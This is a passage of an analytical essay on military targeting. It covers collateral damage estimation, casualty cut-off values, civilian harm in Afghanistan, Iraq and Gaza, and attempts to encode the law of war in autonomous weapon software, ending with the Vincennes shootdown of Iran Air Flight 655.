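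A place such as a school can lose its protection if fighters store weapons there, and the regional commander or a delegate may then approve it as a target. The 2009 version requires the command to take the school off the no-strike list before approving a strike, except when the target is urgent or troops are under fire from the building. If the school shows no sign of returning to civilian use after 12 months, the command should have its civilian code deactivated, which removes it from the list but keeps it under review. If pupils then return, their safety depends on an analyst noticing. The staff must not treat the list as complete and must also search recent images for civilian buildings missing from it.

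### Five levels of estimation

Collateral damage estimation has five levels. At each of the first four, the analyst draws a danger area around the target and looks for civilian buildings or people inside it. If there are none, the result is "low" and the analyst can stop. If there are some, the result is "high" and the analyst goes to a more detailed level.

| Level | What goes in | What a "low" result permits |
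|---|---|---|
| 1 | The target's identity and outline, and one danger radius that covers almost every conventional weapon | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | A radius for guided weapons in general | Any guided weapon of the type considered |
| 3 | A particular warhead, fuse and method of delivery | That weapon with those settings |
| 4 | The construction of nearby buildings, and usually a bomb that explodes underground or inside the target | That weapon, usually with a delayed fuse |
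| 5 | Floor area, people per 1,000 square feet, and the share likely to become casualties | An attack within the cut-off value, sometimes only at certain hours |

Some targets need a level 5 estimate whatever the earlier levels show. They include dual-use facilities, such as a power station that supplies both a base and a town. The analyst counts everyone inside such a facility as a civilian unless intelligence shows otherwise. Human shields whose status is unknown also count as protected people. Both presumptions work much like the treaty's doubt rule.

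A "low" result can still include serious wounds. At the first three levels, the radius marks the distance at which a person standing in the open in a summer uniform has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. If twenty people stood just outside it, up to about two could be expected to suffer serious wounds, and the result would still count as "low." In practice the distances in the tables are conservative, because they are based on the least accurate guidance system and rounded up.

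At level 5, the analyst calculates the casualties for each building:

casualties = (affected floor area ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

For people indoors, the casualty factor is 1 if any part of the building lies in the inner ring of the danger area and 0.25 if the building touches only the outer ring. Suppose a two-storey house measures 40 by 25 feet, so its total floor area is 2,000 square feet, and half of it lies within the danger area. If the tables put six people in every 1,000 square feet at night, the estimate is

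1 × 6 × 0.25 = 1.5

for a house in the outer ring, which rounds up to two casualties. If a corner of the house reaches into the inner ring, the estimate is six. Moving the bomb by a metre could make that difference. If the tables put only two people in the same space by day, the estimate for the inner ring falls to two. With a cut-off of five, the analyst would then mark the target "Day attack only". Used like this, the arithmetic can save lives without anyone deciding how many deaths would be excessive.

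The casualty estimate depends on the density table, which gives the typical number of people in a type of building in a region. Better information about the actual building is supposed to replace the table's figure. The estimate includes injuries as well as deaths, though public debate usually treats it as a number of deaths.

### What the estimate leaves out

The method assumes that weapons work as designed. It leaves out pedestrians and passing cars unless the staff can predict their presence. It also leaves out secondary explosions, such as those in an ammunition store, because nobody can predict them consistently. Tank guns and most aircraft cannon need no estimate.

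A strike in west Mosul on 17 March 2017 involved two of these gaps. US forces dropped a guided bomb on a building to kill two Islamic State snipers on the second floor. According to the trade newspaper Defense Daily, the Pentagon's inquiry found that the bomb also set off explosives the group had planted, and that more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and the general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were there. The investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known.

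Images of the area should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if a commander waives the limit and there is no sign of change. The images used for the Minab strike were reportedly seven years old. If an analyst cannot get a recent image, the 2015 instruction requires a warning to the commander but does not forbid the attack.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn in their instruction that nobody should present a level 5 estimate as a precise "casualty count", and state that the method does not add to or reduce a commander's legal duties. The French armed forces' doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), likewise describes the estimate as a tool to support decisions and not a restrictive framework.

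The estimates may not be accurate. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that the staff had used old census figures and that the Pentagon did not check predicted deaths against actual ones. The Pentagon answered that it was generally impractical to measure how well a single tool reduces casualties. Larry Lewis, who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, disagreed and pointed to observed differences between predicted and actual harm. Lewis and Garlasco have the better case, because a command that predicts 100 casualties over fifty strikes and later finds 300 has learned that its tables are wrong, even if it can't explain any single strike.

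Failures are easier to see than successes because a cancelled strike leaves no victims. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield*, by writers who have served in military operations, acknowledges that perspective can bias people on both sides of the debate. A fair test would need records of the attacks that staff changed or cancelled, and armies rarely publish those.

### The casualty cut-off value

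The cut-off value, which the US military called the NCV, limited what a commander could approve alone. Under the 2015 instruction, a target whose estimate exceeded the NCV needed approval from the defence secretary or the president, unless they had delegated the decision. The NCV was not a legal limit, because it took no account of military advantage. It could also reflect political concerns, such as an ally's sensitivities. According to the instruction, the method is not evidence of what the United States believes customary law requires.

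The instruction does not always separate the two questions. The last of its five questions to answer before an attack is whether the harm would be excessive and whether a higher commander needs to decide. The chapter on level 5 repeats that question but keeps only the part about higher approval. The ban on excessive harm appears further down the same page, but the analyst's worksheet has a box for the casualty estimate and none for military advantage.

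The cut-off seems to have been meant to permit attacks as well as to restrain them. Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force officer, described its origins to Defense Daily. On 7 October 2001, the first night of the war in Afghanistan, a drone crew found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving a house in Kandahar. A military lawyer in Florida stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people nearby were bodyguards, and Omar escaped. Some months later, Central Command held a conference to set numbers in advance, so that a general could tell a doubtful lawyer, "NCV value of 6. There's 4. I'm in." This is the account of one participant, who disliked the result. If it is right, commanders wanted the number partly to end arguments about proportionality, which is a different purpose from sending hard cases up the chain of command.

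Graham (2018), in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, rejects the claim that using such a value is a war crime, because the Rome Statute requires a guilty state of mind. That seems right for the value itself, since a commander can have one and still weigh each attack. But the state-of-mind requirement would not protect a commander who knew that an attack was clearly excessive and relied on the value anyway.

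### A cut-off of five

Suppose a command has a cut-off of five, and all the expected casualties are deaths. One officer wants to bomb a courier who carries messages for a militia, and expects four civilian deaths. Another has found a missile that its crew is preparing to fire at a city, where it could kill 200 people. Destroying the missile would probably kill six civilians.

The officer can authorize the courier strike, although the militia could send another courier tomorrow. The missile strike needs approval from a higher authority. If the crew needs 20 minutes to launch and approval takes 40, following the procedure to protect six people may let 200 others die. Adams (2017) notes that when a strike exceeds the value, the decision moves far beyond the commanders with immediate tactical control.

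The cut-off would cause less trouble if officers applied it as the doctrine intends. The officer hunting the courier would still have to ask whether four deaths were excessive for such a small gain, and might well decide they were. A senior commander could delegate authority over missiles in advance. The 2015 instruction also states that the method should not be the only reason to delay fire on a lawful target, and that it does not limit self-defence.

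That last exception can be abused. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Marguiles, 2025) reports that some US targeting units relied too heavily on claims of self-defence, which let them sidestep the rules of engagement and the normal process for planned attacks. The exception needs to be broad enough to let troops stop a missile launch but narrow enough to keep them from treating a courier as an "imminent threat".

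Another remedy is to set different cut-offs for different targets. Gersten recalled a cut-off of 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. With a cut-off of zero for couriers and 50 for missiles about to launch, the courier strike would go up for review and the missile strike could go ahead at once. But these numbers already reflect a judgment about military advantage, so an officer could more easily mistake them for the answer to the legal test.

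A cut-off for each strike also does not limit the total number of civilian deaths. An officer who bombs ten couriers, with four expected civilian deaths each time, can expect to kill 40 civilians without asking a superior. A command could prevent this by adding up the expected deaths over a week and reviewing the total.

Asking a superior does not guarantee a second opinion either. During the campaign against Islamic State, Gersten sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a value of 15. Austin agreed every time and told Gersten to use his own judgment. The requests may all have been sound, since an officer who has to wake a general is likely to drop the weak ones first. But Austin's consistent agreement could also mean that the review had become a formality.

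### Tighter rules in Afghanistan

The clearest case of procedure restraining force comes from Afghanistan. General Stanley McChrystal, who had signed the 2009 version of the instruction that February, took command of the international forces in June. In July he directed leaders to scrutinize and limit air strikes on residential compounds. He asked commanders to weigh the gain from a strike against losing the population's support, but his directive contained no casualty number. Commanders could still protect their troops in self-defence when they had no other option.

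The UN mission in Afghanistan counted civilian deaths each year:

| Year | Killed in air attacks | Killed by Afghan government and international forces, including air attacks | Killed by all sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 552 | 828 | 2,118 |
| 2009 | 359 | 596 | 2,412 |
| 2010 | 171 | 440 | 2,777 |

Between 2008 and 2010, deaths from air attacks fell by 69% and all deaths caused by the government side fell by 47%, while the number of American troops roughly tripled. Total deaths rose because insurgents killed more people. The figures do not isolate the effect of the directive, because an earlier commander had tightened the rules in 2008 and tactics changed in other ways too. But deaths fell most in air attacks, which the directive had singled out, even though more troops and heavier fighting would normally have raised the number.

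Soldiers complained that the rules put them in danger. In September 2009, insurgents ambushed American and Afghan troops near the village of Ganjgal, and officers at a command post refused repeated requests for artillery fire. Three US Marines and a Navy medic were among the dead. Army investigators blamed negligent leadership at the command post. The directive allowed fire in self-defence, so at least part of the failure seems to have come from people applying it more strictly than its wording required. People are likely to apply any rule too strictly if they are punished more visibly for breaking it than for being too cautious, and officers in Afghanistan knew that killing a family would bring an inquiry.

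### Numbers in Iraq and Gaza

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US commanders needed Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for strikes expected to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported that they proposed more than 50 such strikes and that he approved them all. Human Rights Watch later found that 50 strikes aimed at Iraqi leaders killed dozens of civilians but none of the intended targets. The cut-off was based only on expected civilian deaths, so it could not take into account a strike's low chance of success.

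The numbers reported from Gaza are more disturbing because they applied to strikes on low-level fighters. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an Israeli order issued on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas's attack, let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike on a military target. In earlier wars with Hamas, officers could sometimes risk five. The newspaper also reported a daily limit of 500 endangered civilians across all strikes, which commanders removed within days.

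In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, the database that rated people in Gaza by their likely membership of armed groups. By their account, it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. The army had checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 90% were marked correctly. After that, officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior fighter, and more than 100 for some senior commanders.

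If the 90% accuracy rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it did not belong to an armed group. But the civilian limit could matter far more than the error rate. If 100 strikes on supposed junior fighters each killed the full 20 bystanders allowed, they would kill 2,000 bystanders and 10 people whom Lavender had marked by mistake. A perfect database would prevent 10 of those strikes, sparing the 10 people and 200 bystanders, but the other 90 would still kill 1,800 bystanders. Many strikes surely killed fewer than the limit, but better software would still not prevent most of the harm.

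The estimates were also crude. According to +972, if the army believed that half the residents of a neighbourhood had left, its program counted a house that normally held ten people as holding five. But one house might be empty, and the next might hold all ten residents plus relatives who had fled from elsewhere. A limit of five would allow strikes on both.

The Israeli military disputes much of this. It said that it does not use artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict who is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. It also said that analysts must verify each target independently and that officers assess proportionality for every strike. It acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules changed after 7 October but maintained that they complied with the law.

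The accounts disagree more about how people used the software than about the software itself. A database can rate people without choosing targets, and officers under pressure can complete a required independent check in 20 seconds. The +972 account relies on anonymous sources, and no outside body has inspected the system. The New York Times, which drew on military records and more than 100 interviews, gives stronger support for the looser limits than for the details of Lavender. If officers treated the limit of 20 as permission to attack any fighter, they skipped the proportionality test, whatever the written procedure required.

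### After the cut-off

The US military dropped the cut-off value in 2018. A Pentagon spokesman told Defense Daily that it had not been "effective or useful". Some advocates for civilians regretted the decision. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argued that having a number forced commanders to discuss what harm was acceptable. Chris Woods, who directed the monitoring group Airwars, saw strong evidence that lower values led to less civilian harm. David Deptula, a retired general, replied that the value of zero in force for much of the campaign against Islamic State was much stricter than the law required and gave the group more time to commit atrocities. The battle of Mosul does not settle whether lower values protect civilians, because Washington relaxed the rules at the end of 2016, just as the fighting was moving deeper into a crowded city, and either change could have raised the death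 toll.

Garlasco thought a number was of little use if nobody could trust the estimates, and that a broader practice called civilian harm mitigation had replaced it. The practice involves training troops, tracking casualties, investigating strikes and changing tactics in response. This work depends on staff, and Marguiles cites a finding by the research organization RAND that training in avoiding civilian harm was "negligible" in many US commands. In 2022 Austin, by then defence secretary, approved a plan to build up the staff for this work and set up a civilian protection centre.

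Since 2025 the Pentagon has reversed course. In February 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, and the administration gave commanders more freedom to approve strikes and raids outside recognized war zones. That September, Hegseth promised generals an end to "stupid rules of engagement". The Intercept reported that the protection centre had lost most of its staff by July 2026. The rules for particular operations are secret, and some commanders may still set their own casualty limits.

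## Writing the law into software

A procedure protects civilians only if staff follow it, and officers in a hurry may skip a step or treat a limit as permission to go up to it. Some engineers have therefore tried to write the law into the weapon's software, as explicit rules that a program checks before the weapon fires. A lawyer could read these rules line by line, unlike what a language model learns from text.

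### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, built the best-known example with two colleagues and published it in 2009. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. Arkin's governor sits between the part of a robot that proposes actions and the parts that carry them out. When the robot proposes to fire, the governor either passes the command on or blocks it and reports the reason.

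The programmers write the law as a list of constraints, each with a plain English description and a logical formula. Prohibitions come from the laws of war or the rules of engagement. Obligations to attack, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged", come only from the rules of engagement. The governor checks the prohibitions first, and a single breach blocks the attack. It then checks for an obligation to attack. If there is none, the robot holds fire even when the attack would be lawful, so on this point the governor is stricter than the law.

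In one demonstration, a simulated drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment block to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The mission settings rate the military necessity of such targets at 2 on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Check, in order | Result for the convoy |
|---|---|
| Is the robot certain enough of what the target is? | Yes |
| Does any prohibition apply? | No, the convoy is inside the permitted area and is not itself protected |
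| Do the rules of engagement require an attack? | Yes |
| Where can the drone release its most effective weapon with the least harm? | At a point that spares the hospital and the apartments but may kill people in the taxi |
| Is that much harm acceptable for a target rated 2? | Yes, "low" harm is acceptable |

The drone may therefore drop a 500-pound guided bomb.

The search for a weapon is less thorough than it sounds. The program starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target, tries every release point and keeps the one that does the least harm. If that harm is within the limit, the search ends. The program turns to a weaker weapon only when the stronger one exceeds the limit or would break a prohibition. In the invented data for the demonstration, the bomb has a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and can hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire missile has only a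 20% chance, but its danger radius for civilians is 20 feet, and the drone carries four. If each missile's chance is independent of the others, firing all four succeeds with probability

1 − 0.8^4 ≈ 0.59

and might leave the taxi untouched. A commander could still choose the bomb, because Article 57 requires only feasible precautions and a 41% chance of failure may be too high. But the commander would have to compare the two options, and the governor never does, because the bomb has already passed. If the settings had rated the convoy at 1, no civilian harm would have been acceptable, and the program would have rejected the bomb and tried the missiles.

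In the other published demonstration, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocks the attack. The law bans attacks on cultural property, but the coded prohibition uses nearness as a proxy and covers any identified target near a cultural landmark, so it protects more than the law does. A tank crew that learned of this could park beside a chapel to be safe from the drone, and that would bring the fighting closer to the chapel.

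Both demonstrations gave the governor correct facts, so they showed that the program follows its rules when the facts are right. In the design, the sensors assign each object a class, such as combatant, and a degree of certainty, which the program compares with a threshold that people set before the mission. People also supply the value of the target and the limit on harm, and the program computes the expected harm. Arkin's team described their table of acceptable harm as "purely hypothetical". They assumed that accurate identification would one day be possible and had not yet settled how to combine evidence from several sources.

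None of the governor's checks would catch an error in identification. If the sensors labelled a bus full of farm workers as an enemy convoy, the governor would find no prohibition and an obligation to attack, and it would leave the passengers out of its estimate of civilian harm because it had already counted them as enemies.

The design also lets humans intervene. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a companion program that advises the operator about responsibility before a mission, and discusses what follows if operators can override the governor. Some override seems necessary, since no list of constraints will fit every case. But an operator who can switch off a prohibition can do so for the same bad reasons that engineers built the governor to guard against.

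### Formulas for the legal tests

Later designs follow the military targeting process more closely. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, write the proportionality test as a ratio. An attack is legal if

*IH* / *MA* ≤ *p*

where *IH* is incidental harm, *MA* is military advantage and *p* is the highest ratio that is not excessive. This is the inequality *H* ≤ *k* · *A* with *p* in place of *k*, and it has the same gap, because the law supplies neither a unit for advantage nor a value for *p*.

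*Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) describes a fuller model with two parts. The first lists the possible attacks, removes those aimed at unlawful targets, predicts the results of the rest, and scores each result separately for military advantage and civilian welfare. The second applies the legal tests to those scores. A commander can hand over all of this to the machine or just one task, such as the search for the least harmful option.

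The legal tests are the easier part to program. Zurek and colleagues assume that a filter can already tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, and they say the main difficulty is scoring advantage and harm rather than balancing them. They suggest that experts could write a scoring formula, or that a program could learn to predict the grades people give to a large number of imagined outcomes. With the second method, the program's assessments of proportionality would depend on whom the army hired to do the grading.

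The model deals with uncertainty by multiplying each result's score by its probability and adding up the products. It counts only results with a "reasonable chance" of happening, so somebody has to decide how small a chance to ignore. Suppose a missile has a 2% chance of going astray and hitting a school, killing all 150 people inside. The expected toll from that result is three deaths, but a program that ignored everything below 5% would count none.

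The formulas also show what happens when a machine takes words, or symbols, exactly as written. In the 2023 model, the civilian score falls as expected harm rises. As printed, the proportionality test passes an attack if

advantage ≤ *p* × civilian score

If two attacks would each kill five civilians, and the civilian score is one divided by the number of deaths, both attacks score 0.2. If *p* is 20, the limit is 4. An attack on a guard post with an advantage of 2 passes, and an attack on a headquarters with an advantage of 8 fails. Under the law, however, more advantage can justify more harm, and the ratio in the group's other paper works the same way. The reversal is probably a slip. A reader who knows the rule's purpose will correct it almost without noticing, but a program would apply the rule as written to every target.

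Article 57 requires an attacker to choose the least harmful of several targets that offer a "similar" advantage, but another of Zurek and colleagues' formulas requires the advantages to be equal. If one target scores 7.00 and another 7.01, the program never compares the harm, even if attacking the second would kill ten times as many people. Both mistakes are easy to fix once noticed. *p* is harder to fix because it has no correct value. *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), a companion paper, reports an experimental check of the formal model, but a program can apply a formula perfectly to scores that are wrong.

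### A simulated team

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) simulated a person and an AI agent assessing proportionality together, with no human participants. The model represents the person with numbers, including 0.50 for expertise, 0.40 for trust in the AI and 0.30 for mental workload. The pair have an hour to plan a cyberattack that would shut down air defences in a coastal city and might also cut off hospital equipment and harbour traffic control.

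The AI's authority rises with the person's trust and with the pair's shared understanding of the situation, and falls with uncertainty about the environment. At first the two learn from each other and the proportionality score stays slightly positive. Then trust collapses, the AI loses its authority and the score turns negative. The score is positive for only 44% of the hour, or about 26 minutes, so the plan fails and the commander has to delay, change or abandon it.

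Caution under uncertainty is sensible, but the score does not measure what matters legally, because part of the model's "military advantage" comes from how much authority the AI has. Shutting down the air defences would help the attacking pilots just as much if the planners had stopped trusting their software.

The safeguard is also weaker than it looks. With the published settings, the authority of the AI changes at the rate

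0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared understanding − 0.25 × uncertainty

At the start, trust and shared understanding contribute 0.18 + 0.0875 = 0.2675. Uncertainty is 0.35, on a scale that seems to run from 0 to 1. Even an uncertainty of 1 would subtract only 0.25, so the AI would keep gaining authority. According to the paper, authority must fall whenever uncertainty spikes, but in its equation authority falls only after trust or shared understanding has fallen too.

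### Orders that a machine can check

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general system for keeping AI agents within their legal authority while leaving the hard legal questions to people. It includes a chapter on defence. A military planner writes an order in the usual format and pairs its paragraphs with clauses that a machine can apply. Each clause states a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice it requires. Before the machine acts, a separate component checks the act against the clauses and allows it, denies it or refers it to a named commander. For some kinds of attack, the army can require several officers' systems to agree.

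The machine computes only whether an act falls within its orders. Officers have to settle distinction and proportionality when they write those orders, but the facts may change afterwards. If a drone loses its radio link, it may act only within the limits on area, time and target type that the planner set before launch. Those limits stop it from flying into the next town, but an order to cancel can't reach it until the link returns. Blycha and colleagues use a rescue drone in the mountains as their worked example and leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

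Their system also rejects intelligence whose source or integrity it cannot verify. This would catch a forged file but not an outdated one. The old label on the Minab school would probably have passed, because it came from the official database. The system would have been more useful after the attack. It records which officer approved each attack and on what data, so investigators would not have had to piece that together from several agencies.

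### Refusing a few marked targets

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, make the best case for literal rules by giving the machine much less to do. They regard Arkin's governor as the most advanced attempt at a fully ethical weapon, but think that reasoning about everything the law permits is prone to error. Under their alternative, minimally-just AI, people choose the targets. The weapon only checks for a short list of things it must not hit, such as a red cross, a protected site or a signal of surrender, and aborts if it finds one unexpectedly. One of their examples is a guided bomb falling towards a railway bridge as a passenger train arrives.

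A fixed rule suits this job because the job doesn't require judging how valuable the target is or how many deaths would be excessive. The weapon's mistakes are also easier to accept than the governor's. If it fails to detect a red cross, it does what an ordinary bomb would have done. If it detects one that isn't there, the army loses the chance to strike, which can be serious when the target is firing on its troops but usually matters less when the target is a building.

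In October 2015, an American gunship killed 42 people at the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew had taken off in a hurry without the list. Software that prevented the gun from firing at listed coordinates could have protected the hospital without relying on the judgment of anyone on board.

An enemy could exploit software that refuses to attack anything marked with a red cross by painting one on an ammunition truck. This is illegal, but some armed groups will do it anyway. Galliott and Scholz reply that a red cross is conspicuous, so an army can check the ones it sees against the Red Cross's records and investigate any that don't match. The software also refuses only when the planners did not expect the emblem. If they know that a cross is false, they can take that into account when they order the attack.

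That reply works better for buildings than for vehicles. Suppose that over a year an army's weapons abort 100 attacks because of an unexpected red cross, and 90 of the crosses are genuine. The army has spared 90 protected targets and lost ten lawful ones, which most people would think a good result. If the enemy then paints crosses on 300 trucks, the same rule shields 300 lawful targets. The enemy controls how often this error happens, unlike errors caused by fog, and commanders would soon want to switch the feature off. A better response would be for the weapon to send the picture to an officer, who could confirm the attack and answer for it.

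Enemies can also attack the recognition software. In one experiment that Galliott and Scholz describe, researchers altered stop signs with marks that looked like ordinary wear, and a program read every one as a 45 mph speed limit. The same trick might hide a real red cross, or create one that a weapon detects and people do not. Other researchers found that a different kind of program, which first locates the sign within the scene, still recognized the altered signs every time. Galliott and Scholz find it hard to imagine a disguise that works from every angle and in every light, though they want more research. They also propose publishing the software and its training images so that anyone can look for weaknesses. This would help attackers too, but attackers would probably find the weaknesses eventually, and poorer armies could use the software for free.

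Surrender fits the scheme less well than emblems do. A weapon could recognize an agreed radio beacon, but people who surrender rarely carry one. *Twenty seconds to comply* (Sparrow, 2015) describes recognizing surrender as a serious challenge for autonomous weapons. The short list also leaves out most civilians, such as a family in a car, because they display no emblem. A list of protected sites drawn from the official database would also have omitted the Minab school.

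### Can the legal terms become code?

Critics of the larger designs argue that no amount of engineering will be enough. *Autonomy in the Battlespace*, by the legal scholar Markus Wagner (2012), concludes that distinction and proportionality would make autonomous weapons lawful only in "the rarest of circumstances", and so useless in practice. *LAWS and the Law*, written by Schieman (2022) at the US Military Academy, names three obstacles: the law contains rules of very different kinds, its words vary in meaning, and applying it requires "global reasoning". A hospital illustrates all three. It is protected, but it can lose that protection if fighters shoot from it, usually only after a warning. Whether the warning gave enough time depends on how many patients can walk, which programmers may not have thought to include.

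Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, contrasts the laws of war with the rules of chess, which a program can apply without interpretation. The identity of a chess piece is never in doubt, but a villager with a phone may or may not be taking part in the fighting. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, points out that the law defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant, which gives a programmer no feature for the software to detect. He also divides proportionality into an easy problem, choosing a weapon and an aiming point that limit the harm, and a hard one, deciding whether the attack is worth any civilian deaths. Arkin's governor computes an answer to the easy problem but takes its answer to the hard one from a table.

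This is a good objection to a machine that applies the whole law in any setting, but it is weaker against machines with narrower tasks. As Kwik and colleagues note, a weapon that is poor at telling civilian from military objects may still be lawful if it is meant to work only under water, and where no civilians can be present, there is no civilian harm to weigh. *AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality* (2023) suggests that commanders could also judge proportionality themselves before sending a weapon against a particular target, or give each type of enemy equipment a "price tag", a fixed amount of acceptable civilian damage. It argues that these methods would cover most key tasks in conventional warfare.

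A fixed limit on civilian deaths for each type of target is the least convincing of these. If the limit for a tank is three, the weapon will attack when up to three deaths are expected, whether the tank is leading an assault or ran out of fuel a week ago. A commander who judges one target at a time can treat those two cases differently.

*Beyond the Ban* (Trabucco and Heller, 2022) calls scholars who think autonomous weapons can never comply with the law "techno-pessimists", and compares the weapons with human soldiers. The comparison matters because people cannot define "excessive" either, and the experts in the 2020 survey gave very different answers about how much harm was acceptable. Still, an officer who reaches a doubtful answer can notice that the case is unusual and ask for help, whereas a program does so only if someone has specified what counts as unusual.

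Ashley Deeks, an American legal scholar, takes a middle position and has examined how armies could start coding the law. Partial coding makes most sense where the law already works as a rule, or where a person has supplied the missing value. A program can keep a weapon away from listed coordinates, reject a target file that has no recent image, and rank several weapons by expected harm, but it cannot work out from the treaty how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify.

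### Who makes the judgment

Coding a standard still requires judgment. Someone decided how close to a cemetery is too close for Arkin's robot, and someone would have to choose *p*. The legal scholars Andrew Coan and Harry Surden, writing about judges who use language models to interpret the constitution, call this the conservation of judgment. A tool can move judgment to another person or stage, or spread it among several, but cannot remove it. Zurek and colleagues write that even if their own model ran by itself, its results would depend on the people who wrote its formulas or graded its training examples. They leave open whether that amounts to human control.

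Moving a judgment to the design stage does change it, however. A designer works months ahead, without fear or anger, and has time to consult lawyers, but doesn't know which street the weapon will be used on or who will be there. In Kaplow's terms, coding turns a standard into a rule, so the work of deciding is done in advance. Vestner argues that using AI leads to a "mechanisation" and "objectivisation" of the law of targeting itself. This could happen, for example, if officers get used to a program's limit and begin to treat it as the meaning of "excessive", as some seem to have done with casualty cut-offs.

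The commander who uses the weapon remains responsible for the attack, but that responsibility is hard to exercise if the important choices are hidden in the software. A commander can't judge whether a strike is proportionate without knowing, for example, that the weapon is programmed to allow three civilian deaths for a tank. Designers would need to state such limits in plain words, and commanders would need to be able to lower them.

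Coded mistakes also spread further. An officer who misunderstands "excessive" affects only the attacks that officer approves, while a reversed inequality in the code would affect every weapon that ran it. But anyone who reads the formula can find the error before a weapon fires, and nobody can inspect a commander's sense of proportion in the same way. Armies usually keep their targeting rules secret, though, so the readers would mostly be their own staff and contractors.

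## When target recognition gets the facts wrong

Every rule in a weapon's software depends on a finding of fact. A program that prevents firing near hospitals protects a hospital only if its data identifies the building as one. That information may come from a database, as it did at Minab, or from automatic target recognition, software that detects and classifies possible targets from camera, radar or other sensor data.

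### From an image to a score

Most current recognition programs learn from examples. People label many pictures, and engineers adjust the program until its answers match the labels. A single algorithm might need 10,000 labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a magazine review of Katrina Manson's book about Project Maven. That programme has put AI into American targeting since 2017.

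The trained program scans an image for regions that may contain an object, which is detection. It then compares each region with the classes it knows, which is classification, and gives each class a raw score. A common formula turns the raw scores into numbers that add up to 1. If a program knows only tanks, trucks and buses, and an object gets raw scores of 5, 2 and 1, the confidence that it is a tank is

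e^5 / (e^5 + e^2 + e^1) ≈ 0.94

The formula only compares the three classes with each other, so the 94% is not the probability that the object is a tank. If the object is a combine harvester, the program has no class for it and must still divide 100% among tank, truck and bus. A harvester that looks more like a tank than a truck or bus could also score 94% as a tank.

A program is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 90% of the detections it scores at 90% are correct. Engineers can check this on labelled test images and rescale the scores if they are too high. The correction holds only for images like the ones in the test. Snow, a new camera angle or a different kind of truck can make the program wrong more often without lowering its scores.

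Suppose a weapon may attack only radar trucks, and only when its confidence is above 90% and no civilians are within 200 metres. On an empty road, it identifies a milk tanker as a radar truck with 94% confidence. All its checks pass, so it attacks and kills the driver. The program applied its rules perfectly but attacked a civilian, and following the same rules more strictly would not have saved the driver. Whether the commander broke the law is a separate question that depends on whether it was reasonable to rely on the program in that place.

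### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, with about 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system tracked the airliner accurately but could not identify the type of aircraft. The crew had about seven minutes to do that while also fighting Iranian gunboats.

Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew told Captain Rogers, who commanded it:

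| | What the ship's systems recorded | What the captain heard |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | A code in a mode that any aircraft can use | A code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | Climbing from take-off until the missiles hit | Falling, in the last half minute |
| Route | Inside the 20-mile-wide civilian airway | Off its route and moving into an attack position |

The wrong code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The sailor responsible for identification had aimed the ship's signal reader at the Bandar Abbas airfield, which the military and airlines shared, and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away from it. The code appeared only once, briefly. One officer suggested the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the command centre disputed the F-14 label.

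The error about altitude is harder to explain. A petty officer repeatedly called out, and eventually shouted, that the aircraft was descending, although the display at his station would have shown it climbing. The captain's air defence adviser passed the report on without checking his own display, because he had worked with these sailors and trusted them. The large screens the captain watched did not show altitude. Navy medical staff suggested that the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit.

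The Pentagon then repeated the crew's version. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially told the public that the airliner had been diving and was outside its normal corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

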